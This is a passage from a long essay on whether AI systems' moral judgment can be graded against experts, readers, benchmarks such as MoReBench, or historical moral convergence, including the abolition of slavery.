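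The two reports are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over in particular experiments, while Lindsey described what often happens. Both concern behaviour that researchers could already classify as good or bad. When a model is trained to advise on ordinary dilemmas and learns from this not to misbehave in fictional ones, it is applying standards its developers share to new situations. This doesn't show that its judgment is better than theirs.

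## Agreement with moral philosophers

Developers who don't want to rely on their own moral opinions can ask professional ethicists. MedEthEx, a program from 2006, learned from a single medical ethicist. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes how the ethicist considered situations a doctor might face, such as a patient refusing treatment. The ethicist rated how each possible response bore on four duties (respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and said which response was right. The program then searched for a rule that would reproduce all these verdicts and predict the ethicist's view of new cases. It needed one definite answer for each training case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

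At best, MedEthEx could give the answer that one particular ethicist would have given. Researchers who test language models use experts in other ways. Some show readers advice from an expert and from a model, and ask which is better. Others score models against lists of points that philosophers think a good answer should cover.

### Readers who preferred the machine

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared his advice with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people judged advice on 50 dilemmas and rated GPT-4o's as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

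"More morally correct" here means that more readers thought it was correct. The researchers had no answer key, and the readers may have been responding to the writing. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah did. The same doubt arose about an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), in which American adults compared ten pairs of moral judgments, one in each pair by GPT-4 and the other by an undergraduate, and rated GPT-4's more highly. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style.

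Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tried to deal with both problems in a Wharton School study, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write like him. Terwiesch told Scientific American that the model "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". They also recruited better-qualified readers, including 17 experts (academics and clergy) and 69 business students, along with 100 people from an online panel. The 20 dilemmas had all appeared after GPT-4's release, so the model couldn't have memorised Appiah's answers.

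Readers who rated one piece of advice at a time, without knowing its source, gave GPT-4's advice and the human's about the same marks. Readers who saw both side by side chose GPT-4's 57 percent of the time overall (60 percent for the online panel, 51 percent for the students and 56 percent for the experts). But there were only 11 experts in this comparison, and their choices are compatible with a true rate of preference for GPT-4 anywhere from about 34 to 75 percent. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether experts prefer GPT-4's advice.

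Meincke and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 642 people. Before seeing any advice, people wanted it from an AI in only 27 percent of cases. A second group read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled and preferred the AI's 47 percent of the time. A third group read the same advice without labels and preferred the AI's 54 percent of the time. The 27 and 47 percent figures are hard to compare, because the first group said whom they would rather ask and the second said which advice was more useful. The difference between 47 and 54 percent is easier to interpret, since only the labels changed. It implies that readers who saw the labels were not judging the quality of the advice alone.

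The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports similar suspicion. Across four studies, over 2,600 participants trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, especially when the AI based its advice on utilitarian principles. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian (who works at Google DeepMind) and Palminteri (2026) collected judgments on standard dilemmas from people and from two models of the GPT-3.5 family. Some dilemmas were impersonal, such as pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and others were personal, such as pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. New participants guessed whether a person or a model had written each judgment and said whether they agreed with it.

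Participants guessed right 64 percent of the time for the older model's set of judgments and 71 percent for the newer one's. In the personal dilemmas, they agreed with the newer model more than with the human writers. But overall they agreed less with judgments they believed came from an AI, whoever had really written them. Some participants may have first disagreed with a judgment and then decided that a machine must have produced it. The Wharton experiment doesn't have this problem, because the researchers randomly chose who saw the labels.

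According to Knowledge at Wharton, Appiah attributes the Wharton result to the model's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average". If he is right, readers' ratings are a poor way to look for superior moral judgment, because most readers would favor advice close to what most people already think and give lower ratings to an adviser who was right about something most people get wrong.

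### Philosophers rated no better than anyone else

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave short moral scenarios to six models and some ordinary people. For each scenario, each model and person listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and identified what other information would help. About 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs, judging each of the five tasks separately.

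Kilov and colleagues turned these comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. If answerer A has score a and answerer B has score b, the chance that a reader prefers A's answer is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Ordinary people's answers were the baseline, with a score of zero. In the first experiment, which used published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than people on any task. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so it should win about 58 percent of comparisons with an ordinary person.

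Published scenarios make it easy to pick out what matters morally, because they contain little irrelevant detail and use words like "steal" and "lie" that show where the problem is. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 unpublished scenarios with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. Three of the six models did significantly worse than ordinary people at this task. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored −0.35, equivalent to winning about 41 percent of comparisons. All of these models are now well out of date, and newer ones may handle irrelevant detail better.

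The second experiment also included professional moral philosophers, and their answers did no better than ordinary people's on any of the five tasks. Philosophers may not be especially good at these tasks, or the readers, who weren't philosophers, may have been unable to recognize better answers. The experiment can't tell us which explanation is right, which is an example of the credentials problem.

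The readers seem to have found the comparisons difficult. On average, 73 percent of them sided with the majority on each comparison, but the average would be 64 percent if eight readers chose at random, because random votes usually split unevenly. The human answers also had an advantage, because the researchers chose the best of several answers from the people and the philosophers but used each model's first answer.

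### Grading against the philosophers' own lists

Researchers can take ordinary readers out of the grading by having philosophers write the marking scheme. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues did this in 2025 for MoReBench, a test of 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with a list of criteria for a good analysis. In the 500 public cases, the lists average about 23 criteria, each weighted by importance. A model writes an analysis of the dilemma, and a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks whether the analysis meets each criterion. Leading models score roughly 60 to 75 percent.

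Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores make the models look worse than they are. (Lazar also worked on *Discerning What Matters*.) The philosophers had listed everything that might matter, while the models had written essays, and a good essay leaves things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore had each model do the philosophers' task and write its own list of criteria for 100 of the cases. GPT-OSS-120B then checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in each list. The table shows this "capture" rate beside each model's essay score on the same cases.

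| Model | Philosophers' points captured by its list | Score for its essays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The fourth row makes the top three less impressive. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), captured more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. On average, the frontier models beat the small ones by about 15 percentage points on essays but by less than three on lists.

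Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of what matters in these dilemmas, and that further training determines how well they can organise it. This may well be true, but it also means that the capture rate hardly distinguishes a very capable model from a weak one. Claude Opus 4.6 has a capture rate of 89 percent, and a future system with better moral judgment than any philosopher might reach only 90 percent.

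One reason is that the measure doesn't penalize extra items, so a long or general list has an advantage. On another sample of 100 cases, the philosophers wrote 2,264 criteria and GPT-5.4 wrote 3,619, about 36 per case. Length doesn't fully explain the scores, since Claude Opus 4.6 captured slightly more than GPT-5.4 with a shorter list. A useful control would be to write one generic list (who is affected, what the long-term consequences are, whether anyone has made a promise), attach it to all 100 cases without reading them, and see how much it captures. Another would be to check one philosopher's list against a second philosopher's. A score of 86 percent would be remarkable if philosophers captured only 70 percent of each other's points, but not if they captured 95 percent. Zhu and Lazar raise a similar problem about the essays. Without human essays for comparison, nobody can say whether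 a score of 60 percent is below, at or above human level.

A list can also include every relevant point without showing the disagreement. In the case of the woman who promised to help her friend move house, the program and the panel of ethicists would probably produce nearly the same list: the promise, the friend's reliance on it, the brother's distress and whether someone else could help. They differ in how much weight they give each point.

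### Insight or padding

Zhu and Lazar also looked for points that only a model or only a philosopher had made. They counted a point only if both a numerical measure of text similarity and GPT-5.4 identified it as unique. GPT-5.4 read both lists and picked out what was missing from each. The researchers chose the 100 cases in which the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points. Even so, across 11 models they counted 5,748 points unique to a model and 2,542 unique to a philosopher, a ratio of 2.26.

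These totals count a philosopher's point once for every model that missed it. On average, each model made about five points per case that the philosopher didn't, and missed about two that the philosopher made.

Some of the extra points are good. In one case, a music journalist must decide whether to write an admiring article about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. GPT-5.4's response included the point that the journalist is a lifelong fan and so may be biased, which wasn't on the philosopher's list. But it left out two points that were on the list, that the other band members may have done nothing wrong and that someone else might write the article anyway.

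Other points would fit almost any case. In a dilemma about cooling the climate, for example, one of DeepSeek's extra criteria was that the answer should logically connect its facts and moral considerations to its proposed action, which is sound advice but not specific to the climate.

Zhu and Lazar had a smaller model sort the unique points by type, which makes it possible to estimate how much each type contributes to the difference.

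| Type of point | Only a model | Only a philosopher |
|---|---|---|
| Practical wisdom or framing | 2,559 | 542 |
| Uncertainty and limits of perspective | 829 | 285 |
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 878 | 917 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 397 | 237 |
| Obligations of a role | 173 | 176 |

Nearly half of the models' extra points fall in the first row, which includes presenting a dilemma in a balanced way and suggesting practical steps. In the last three rows, which cover most of what moral theories disagree about, the models have 1,448 unique points and the philosophers have 1,330, a ratio of 1.09 compared with 2.26 overall. A person in trouble may need practical advice more than another consideration about rights. But the overall ratio mostly reflects the models' additional advice about how to think and what to do next, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some people wouldn't count this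 as moral content.

One weakness of the checking is that Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4 to help decide which points were unique, and its own list had the best ratio, 4.44, though that may be because the list was long. The two methods also give very different estimates of how much the lists overlap. By text similarity alone, 46.5 percent of the philosophers' points had no close match among the models' points, whereas in the comparison using GPT-OSS-120B, frontier models missed only 11 to 16 percent. Zhu and Lazar didn't rely on text similarity alone because, they warn, it is a crude guide to moral meaning.

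### A more generous marking scheme

The models' essays scored low despite the models' apparent knowledge. Zhu and Lazar think this is because many of the philosophers' criteria were too demanding. In one dilemma, a student wants to bring a German shepherd to college. The philosopher's criterion is whether the essay "honestly assesses" if a small dormitory room is a "suitable and humane" place for a large, active dog. A model's criterion is whether the essay considers the dog's welfare and whether campus life suits it. The same essay failed the philosopher's criterion and met the model's. Across 5,181 such pairs, essays met the philosophers' version 81.4 percent of the time and the models' version 89.4 percent.

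Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include and not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked the philosophers' 11,450 public criteria against this rule and rewrote those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models changed 44 percent of the criteria, and the average essay score then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent.

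Zhu and Lazar's complaint is fair. If an exam board tells its markers to reward any good argument and they reward only their favourites, the candidates deserve better marks. But the rewriting also removed things that a careful philosopher might notice. One original criterion required an answer to describe the bad precedent a patient would set by habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The new version requires it to address the significance of the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating. An answer can meet this by acknowledging that the therapist recommended the medication and that the patient has doubts.

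After the criteria were rewritten, the best and worst models scored closer together. Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 89.0 percent, against 90.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. The new criteria may well be fairer, but if a very small model scores within about a point of a frontier model, the test can't show much about which has better judgment.

In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism of MoReBench, which is that whether an answer mentions a consideration doesn't show whether the reasoning used it. They want experts to write down what each moral theory implies for particular cases, so that researchers can test whether a model applies a theory correctly. That would be an improvement, and philosophers who reject Kant's theory could still agree on whether a model had applied it properly. But like a proof checker, the test would check only whether a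 conclusion follows from the theory, not whether the theory is right. A model could apply both Kant's theory and utilitarianism correctly and still give the woman two different, well-argued answers about her Saturday.

### Right answers for poor reasons

Julia Haas and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that moral *performance*, producing acceptable answers, is different from moral *competence*, the ability to produce them for appropriate reasons. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, summarise the worry behind this distinction as a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. MoReBench is open to this problem because philosophers have published a great deal of moral reasoning that models can imitate.

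Researchers can look for unstable moral commitments in a model without asking an ethicist, much as they tested the chess program Leela by rotating the board. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that tended to answer "no", a pattern people didn't show, so that rephrasing a question could reverse the models' recommendation.

Libert and colleagues tested nine frontier models in three simulated jobs. In one, an AI agent monitors a factory and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that it should act at once. The researchers wrote the scenario in five different wordings and at five levels of danger, then ran it many times. They looked for four things:

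1. *Stability.* The wording shouldn't change the decision.
2. *Monotonicity.* As the danger grows, the model may change its decision at some point, but it shouldn't switch back and forth.
3. *Decisiveness.* The model shouldn't act half the time and wait half the time in identical situations.
4. *Pareto viability.* If everyone affected prefers one option and the authorities allow it, the model should choose it.

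No model passed in all three jobs. In the worst cases, rewording alone changed how often a model chose an action by 99 percentage points. The wordings were meant to be morally equivalent, so if the case had a right answer, the model must have been wrong under at least one of them.

Failing these tests is good evidence against a moral adviser, but passing them is weak evidence in its favour, because a system that always declined to act would pass the first three perfectly.

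### The score of a perfect judge

Suppose that moral questions have right answers and that experts get 80 percent of yes-or-no cases right. A judge who got every case right would then agree with the experts 80 percent of the time, while one who copied the experts' answers, including their mistakes, would agree 100 percent of the time. The same problem arises when a diagnostic test is graded against the judgments of a panel of doctors.

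More generally, let e be the share of cases that the experts get right and a the share that the machine gets right. If their mistakes are unrelated, then

agreement = a × e + (1 − a) × (1 − e)

If the experts are right 80 percent of the time, a machine that is right 90 percent of the time would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for agreement with them. The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong. The machine makes half as many mistakes as the experts, but its score looks like that of a student who has learned about three-quarters of the material.

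The experts are right on only 80 of every hundred questions, so a machine that agrees with them more often than that must share some of their mistakes. If a developer trains a system to agree with them 95 percent of the time, at least 15 of every hundred of its answers will be mistakes it shares with them.

Researchers can reduce this problem by using a panel. If five experts judge independently and each is right 80 percent of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

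10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

A perfect machine would then score 94 percent. This is an example of the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. With enough independent experts, the majority would almost never be wrong.

The theorem fails if the experts share their errors. If all five are wrong about the same 20 percent of cases, the majority is right 80 percent of the time and the other four experts add nothing. In a milder version, all five share a false assumption that makes them all wrong on one question in ten. On the rest, each is independently right about 89 percent of the time, so each is still right 80 percent of the time overall. The majority of five is then right about 89 percent of the time overall. A panel of a thousand would reach 90 percent, the maximum for a panel of any size.

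When experts are usually wrong about some kind of question, a majority vote is wrong even more often than a single expert. Five independent judges who are each right 40 percent of the time reach a correct majority only 32 percent of the time. A panel of respectable moralists judging slavery in 1700 might have been in this position.

### How reliable are the experts?

Nobody knows whether 80 percent is realistic for moral philosophers, but their disagreements set some limits on the figure. In the PhilPapers surveys, David Bourget and David Chalmers polled 931 professional philosophers in 2009 and 1,785 in 2020. In 2020 about 32 percent leaned towards deontology (theories centred on duties, such as Kant's), 31 percent towards consequentialism and 37 percent towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character.

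They agree more about some particular cases. About 63 percent would pull the lever to divert the trolley and 13 percent wouldn't, compared with 68 and 8 percent in 2009. About 82 percent thought abortion in the first three months is ordinarily permissible. However, about 48 percent thought eating meat is ordinarily permissible, while 27 percent favoured vegetarianism and 18 percent veganism. If exactly one of these positions is right, at most 48 percent of the philosophers hold it.

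The survey questions aren't a fair sample of moral questions, because they cover things that philosophers argue over. Philosophers aren't polled on whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. Experts might be right nearly every time on questions like that, but so is everyone else, so a machine could show that it is better than people only on questions that divide the experts. Their errors probably aren't independent, since philosophers read many of the same books and learn from many of the same teachers.

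Philosophical training doesn't seem to protect moral judgments from irrelevant influences such as the order in which cases are presented. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave people pairs of related dilemmas, such as the lever and the footbridge, in different orders. The order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and it also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second study, published in 2015, the effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the cases or were experts on that issue. Making them pause to think about other versions of the case didn't reduce the effects either.

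The order in which someone reads two cases can't change which answers are right, so some of these philosophers must have been wrong. But these are only a few famous puzzles. Philosophers could be as easily swayed on them as anyone else and still be much better at spotting a bad argument or a missing distinction.

Regina Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, considers a reply that philosophers often make to findings like these. When ordinary people have poor intuitions about infinite sets, nobody concludes that mathematicians do too, so perhaps trained moral philosophers deserve the same credit. Jesper Ryberg objects that mathematics and chess have a clear "quality parameter". Proofs are valid or invalid, and players win or lose, regardless of anyone's intuitions. A moral philosopher who rejects a theory because it has a counterintuitive implication gets no later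 confirmation that the rejection was correct.

Ryberg also points out that novices have few immediate intuitions about a difficult proof or chess position, while nearly everyone has strong ones about moral cases. Rini answers that people without training also have strong opinions about how objects move, what is causing their headache and whether a defendant is guilty, yet physicists, doctors and judges are still experts. Rini concludes that moral philosophers might be experts in the way that physicists, doctors and judges are, even if not in the way that chess players are.

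This answers the point about novices well, but it does less to show that anyone could confirm a philosopher's expertise. Physicists can check their judgments against experiments, and doctors can often check theirs against later outcomes. The law is closer to ethics, since no instrument can detect whether a judge has read a statute correctly. But higher courts can overrule a judge, and their decisions partly settle what the law is. Few people would accept that a committee of ethicists could similarly settle whether the woman ought to keep her promise.

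### A ladder of graders

If experts can't grade a machine that is far above them, perhaps they can grade one that is slightly above them. Bentham’s Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" that works like this:

1. Human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they agree with the conclusions.
2. Developers use the grades to train systems that are somewhat better at philosophy than the graders.
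3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after that, and so on.

The plan depends on people being better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of recent decades. Many people can see that Parfit's work is excellent, but hardly any of them could have written it. Similarly, it is easier to follow a forced checkmate than to find one, and the proof assistant Lean can check proofs that nobody could have written by hand.

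In those fields, though, people who recognise good work have a rule to apply. It is less clear what people recognise in Parfit. They can admire his clarity and his original arguments and objections, and still reject his conclusions. Most philosophers would rate both Singer and Korsgaard very highly on those qualities. A ladder that started with Singer might lead to a brilliant utilitarian, and one that started with Korsgaard to a brilliant Kantian, even if every grader did the job properly. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this could happen, and that graders may be unable to recognise better work beyond some level. The suggested safeguard is to build several ladders and trust the results where they converge.

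Mistakes could also accumulate. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of correctly identifying a better successor, the chance of ten generations without a mistake is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A later generation might notice and correct an earlier mistake, but this would be less likely if the mistake were a shared taste, such as a liking for long lists of considerations, because each generation would have learned that taste from the one before.

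The existing evidence on the first step isn't encouraging, since readers in a study by Kilov and colleagues didn't rate philosophers' answers above ordinary people's. Philosophers reading full-length arguments in their own field might do considerably better.

Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are running a competition for philosophical essays written mainly by AI, on any topic, each submitted with a report on how it was produced. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and results are planned for the end of January 2027. The judges, who include Chalmers and the ethicist Hilary Greaves, will rank the AI essays against one another, so the results won't show how the winner compares with a good essay by a human philosopher. It would be informative to see how far the judges agree, particularly about essays that defend a view some of them reject.

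## Convergence of moral views over time

A panel of respectable moralists in 1700 would probably have failed a machine for condemning slavery, whereas a similar panel in 1900 would have failed it for defending slavery. If moral opinion improves over time, people could grade a machine by whether opinion later moves towards its verdicts, without relying on today's experts.

The main argument that opinion improves appeals to convergence. When people who started with very different beliefs get better information, reason more carefully and end up agreeing, the best explanation may be that they have found the truth. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, gives the origin of the Earth as an example. In one ancient Egyptian account, the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture. In an Iroquois account, a muskrat made the continents by piling mud on a turtle's back. Astronomers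 in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now agree that the Earth formed from a cloud of gas and dust about 4.5 billion years ago.

### A trend towards liberal values

Huemer argues that moral beliefs have followed the same pattern. He defines liberalism broadly, as the view that people are moral equals, individuals deserve respect, and gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong. Over the past few centuries, every country has outlawed slavery, most have given up torture as a method of investigation, and women have won the vote. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. The European murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3.

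These changes all point the same way, and Huemer thinks this would be a strange coincidence if nobody was learning anything. He suggests a mechanism that works roughly like this:

1. Most people take most of their moral beliefs from their culture and emotions, and many of those beliefs are badly wrong.
2. A few people are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of the errors. They rarely get far ahead. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but wouldn't extend this to atheists, because he thought promises and oaths had no hold on them.
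3. These reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to have more influence, so they gradually bring other people round.
4. The next generation starts from the improved position and repeats the process.

On this account, slavery ended because it was unjust. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, the injustice made abolition likely, even though it did not itself cause anyone to act. This would answer Harman, who argued that an act's wrongness never helps explain what people observe.

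A sceptic will doubt that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and Huemer has no answer key to check them against. The evidence has to come from the trend itself, and its strength depends on how likely the trend would have been anyway:

odds after = odds before × P(trend | people are learning moral truths) / P(trend | they aren't)

Suppose someone starts with even odds that moral learning has occurred. If the trend had an 80 percent chance of happening with moral learning and a 10 percent chance without it, the odds rise to eight to one. But if other causes made the chance without moral learning 60 percent, the odds rise only to four to three, or a probability of about 57 percent.

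### How far philosophers have converged

David Chalmers, who helped run the PhilPapers surveys, sets a demanding standard in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). He asks whether a field has shown "large collective convergence to the truth" on its big questions. *Convergence* is an increase in agreement over a given period. It is *collective* if it extends across the whole field, and *large* if it matches what mathematics and the natural sciences achieved on their own big questions over the same period. The answer also has to be correct, since a field can converge on a wrong one. Philosophers have moved a long way towards atheism, for example, which a theist will say is a mistake.

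Chalmers looks at the questions that were big at the start of the period. Using today's big questions would be misleading, because disagreement is part of what makes a question big. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 open problems, and by the time Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy* provides a comparable list, and philosophers have not reached a consensus on any of its problems.

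Chalmers thinks philosophers keep disagreeing because they can usually reject a premise without much embarrassment. When a view faces a good argument, its defenders therefore tend to develop a more sophisticated version of it instead of abandoning it. Singer's critics do this when they reject his principle about preventing bad things but still accept a duty to rescue the child in the pond.

One possible exception is whether all people are equal. Philosophers did converge on that question, but Chalmers thinks their agreement reflects a broader convergence in society. If so, counting philosophers and the public separately would count much of the same evidence twice.

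### How slavery ended

John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in his youth. He was deeply religious at the time and had no moral qualms about it, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. He came to look back on it with horror only much later, when abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade. Newton left the sea in 1754 and publicly condemned the trade in 1788. He had known what happened on slave ships for more than thirty years, so new information is unlikely to have changed his mind. The campaigners' arguments may have persuaded him, or just seeing so many people take the question seriously.

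The campaign had started a year earlier, when a small group in London formed a committee to persuade Parliament to end the British slave trade. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, attributes its timing to circumstances that the American Revolution created. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), petitions then flooded Parliament, and people from different classes and churches stopped buying sugar grown by enslaved workers, but the campaign stalled when the French Revolution produced a conservative backlash in Britain.

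Enslaved people didn't need to be persuaded that slavery was wrong. In 1791 those in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, revolted, and in 1804 the victors declared the independent state of Haiti. France had abolished slavery in 1794, while fighting to keep the colony, but Napoleon restored it in other French colonies in 1802. Britain ended its slave trade in 1807. By the 1830s about a fifth of British people over 15 had signed a petition for abolition. After a large revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831, Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire. It paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave the enslaved people nothing.

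Elsewhere, abolition took more force. Slavery in the United States ended with a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers, and Abraham Lincoln issued the Emancipation Proclamation partly to help win it. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships. Brazil banned the import of slaves later that year, but slavery remained legal there until 1888. The number of countries that have abolished slavery is therefore a poor guide to how many societies changed their minds by thinking the question through.

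### Abolition as moral learning

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks people learned something from all this, partly through the revolts and boycotts. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she argues that people discover what they owe each other by living under different rules and finding out whether everyone can accept them. Thinking hard is not enough, because powerful people easily mistake what suits them for what is right.

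Anderson's example is the Marquis de Condorcet, an abolitionist who proved the jury theorem and was among the better reasoners of his day. He thought women should have equal rights immediately, because anything less violated their rights. He also thought slavery violated the rights of the enslaved, but he proposed to free them over several decades, partly so that their owners wouldn't be ruined. Anderson concludes that Condorcet's reasoning was biased.

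Defenders of slavery in the American South wrote that enslaved people were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson replies that people kept escaping from slavery to the North, while free workers did not travel south and ask to be enslaved. This is a good check by the standards of moral debate, because the workers' own choices contradicted the claim about which life was better for them.

The escapes refuted a factual claim, though. A slaveholder could concede the point and still defend slavery by appealing to the Bible or to a theory of racial hierarchy. Anderson draws the moral conclusion from the facts using *contractualism*, the view that the correct moral principles are those that everyone could agree to live by. If that view is right, every escape and deliberately broken tool was direct evidence that slavery was wrong. People who reject contractualism can treat the same acts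 as evidence that slavery made people miserable, and then argue about how much that misery matters.

Slaveholders also refused to accept the rules of a society without slavery, and many fought a war over it. Anderson would discount their refusal because power and money had biased them. McGrath and Sherman agree that this is reasonable, but it only gives a reason to distrust one side. Anderson compares her methods to blinding in drug trials, which makes a conclusion more reliable without guaranteeing that it is true.

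Emancipation then raised the question of what freedom should involve. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) looks at experiments with free labour in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. In all three, freed people contested the terms and ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists' principles would have given them. Their part in the experiments also corrected some racist beliefs about them. In Jamaica, many freed people left the plantations to farm their own plots, and sugar production fell sharply. Planters took this as a sign that emancipation had failed, but someone who thought freedom should let people leave the plantations could see it as a success.

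### Other reasons for people to agree

A *debunking* argument traces a belief to a cause that would have produced it whether or not it was true. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains this with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that somebody slipped you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true (one species does grow wild there), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In the evolutionary version of the argument, the cause is natural selection, which shaped people's values by favouring whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not the resulting values match moral truth.

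Huemer replies that liberal values spread much too fast for evolution to explain. Racial segregation was respectable in much of the United States until the 1960s, and attitudes then changed too quickly for the cause to be genetic. He accepts that evolutionary explanations can debunk older beliefs, such as the belief that one's own group matters more than others, because this makes it more plausible that liberals have overcome a bias. His opponents therefore need to explain the spread of liberal values by a cause that works faster than evolution.

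Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, offers several explanations for the convergence. Huemer's argument relies on many societies moving the same way on many issues, but Hopster points out that the societies influenced each other and the issues were linked. Campaigners against slavery also argued against racism, and campaigners for women's rights borrowed their language. Countries copied, pressured and conquered each other. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together in 1948, after a war that had affected most of them. Many countries also became richer, healthier and more industrial over the same period, so they faced similar problems, which often lead to similar rules.

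Hopster also argues from the timing of abolition. People had questioned slavery long before they abolished it, so a new moral insight can't be the whole explanation. Citing the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, Hopster argues that abolitionists succeeded once wage labour offered a workable alternative. Abolition was not clearly in Britain's economic interest, but industrialisation also gave more influence to people who had little money invested in slavery and so had little to lose by listening to the arguments against it.

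In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) puts more weight on self-interest. Most people dislike being beaten, robbed or ordered about, and when they gain enough power they demand rules against it. On this view, hunter-gatherers did this long ago by overthrowing dominant males, farming societies brought hierarchy back, and modern liberalism is partly a return to the older arrangement. As life becomes safer, people also find it easier to empathise with strangers, which makes them more liberal.

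Self-interest explains why oppressed groups fight for themselves, but it doesn't explain as well why so many people now worry about farm animals, which can't organise. Cofnas attributes that concern to empathy, and argues that empathy doesn't track moral truth either, because natural selection produced it for other reasons. But if suffering matters morally, the ability to notice it in others helps people form accurate moral beliefs, wherever that ability came from. If suffering doesn't matter, empathy changes people's moral beliefs without making them more accurate. Whether empathy debunks liberal values or supports them therefore depends on a moral question.

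Cofnas concludes that convergence by itself supports neither realism nor anti-realism, because we would expect much the same trend if either were true, so the ratio in the odds formula is close to one. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* similarly argues that a realist needs separate evidence that people converged for the right reasons. *Moral Teleology* accepts that moral progress is possible but attributes it to cultural evolution, and argues that realism can't account for it.

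Moral realists can reply that wealth, literacy and contact with strangers lead moral views to converge by improving people's information and reasoning. Geologists also need salaries and laboratories, and nobody thinks this discredits geology. However, geologists can also check their conclusions against the rocks, and ethics has no equivalent check.

Brown's history offers another test of whether moral insight made abolition likely. According to 80,000 Hours, Brown argues that although people in many civilisations questioned slavery, a lasting movement against it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. If abolition had been bound to happen, several such movements should have appeared independently. A single case is weak evidence, and the British movement's success may have made a second one unnecessary. Still, the lack of other independent movements weakens the analogy with science,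 where different people often make the same discovery separately.

### Change without convergence

Huemer's data mostly concern the direction in which moral views have changed. Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress* objects that convergence is about how much opinions differ, and that they may differ no less now than they did thousands of years ago. If support for gay rights rises from 20 to 80 percent in one country and from 10 to 30 percent in another, both have become more liberal, but the gap between them has grown from 10 to 50 points.

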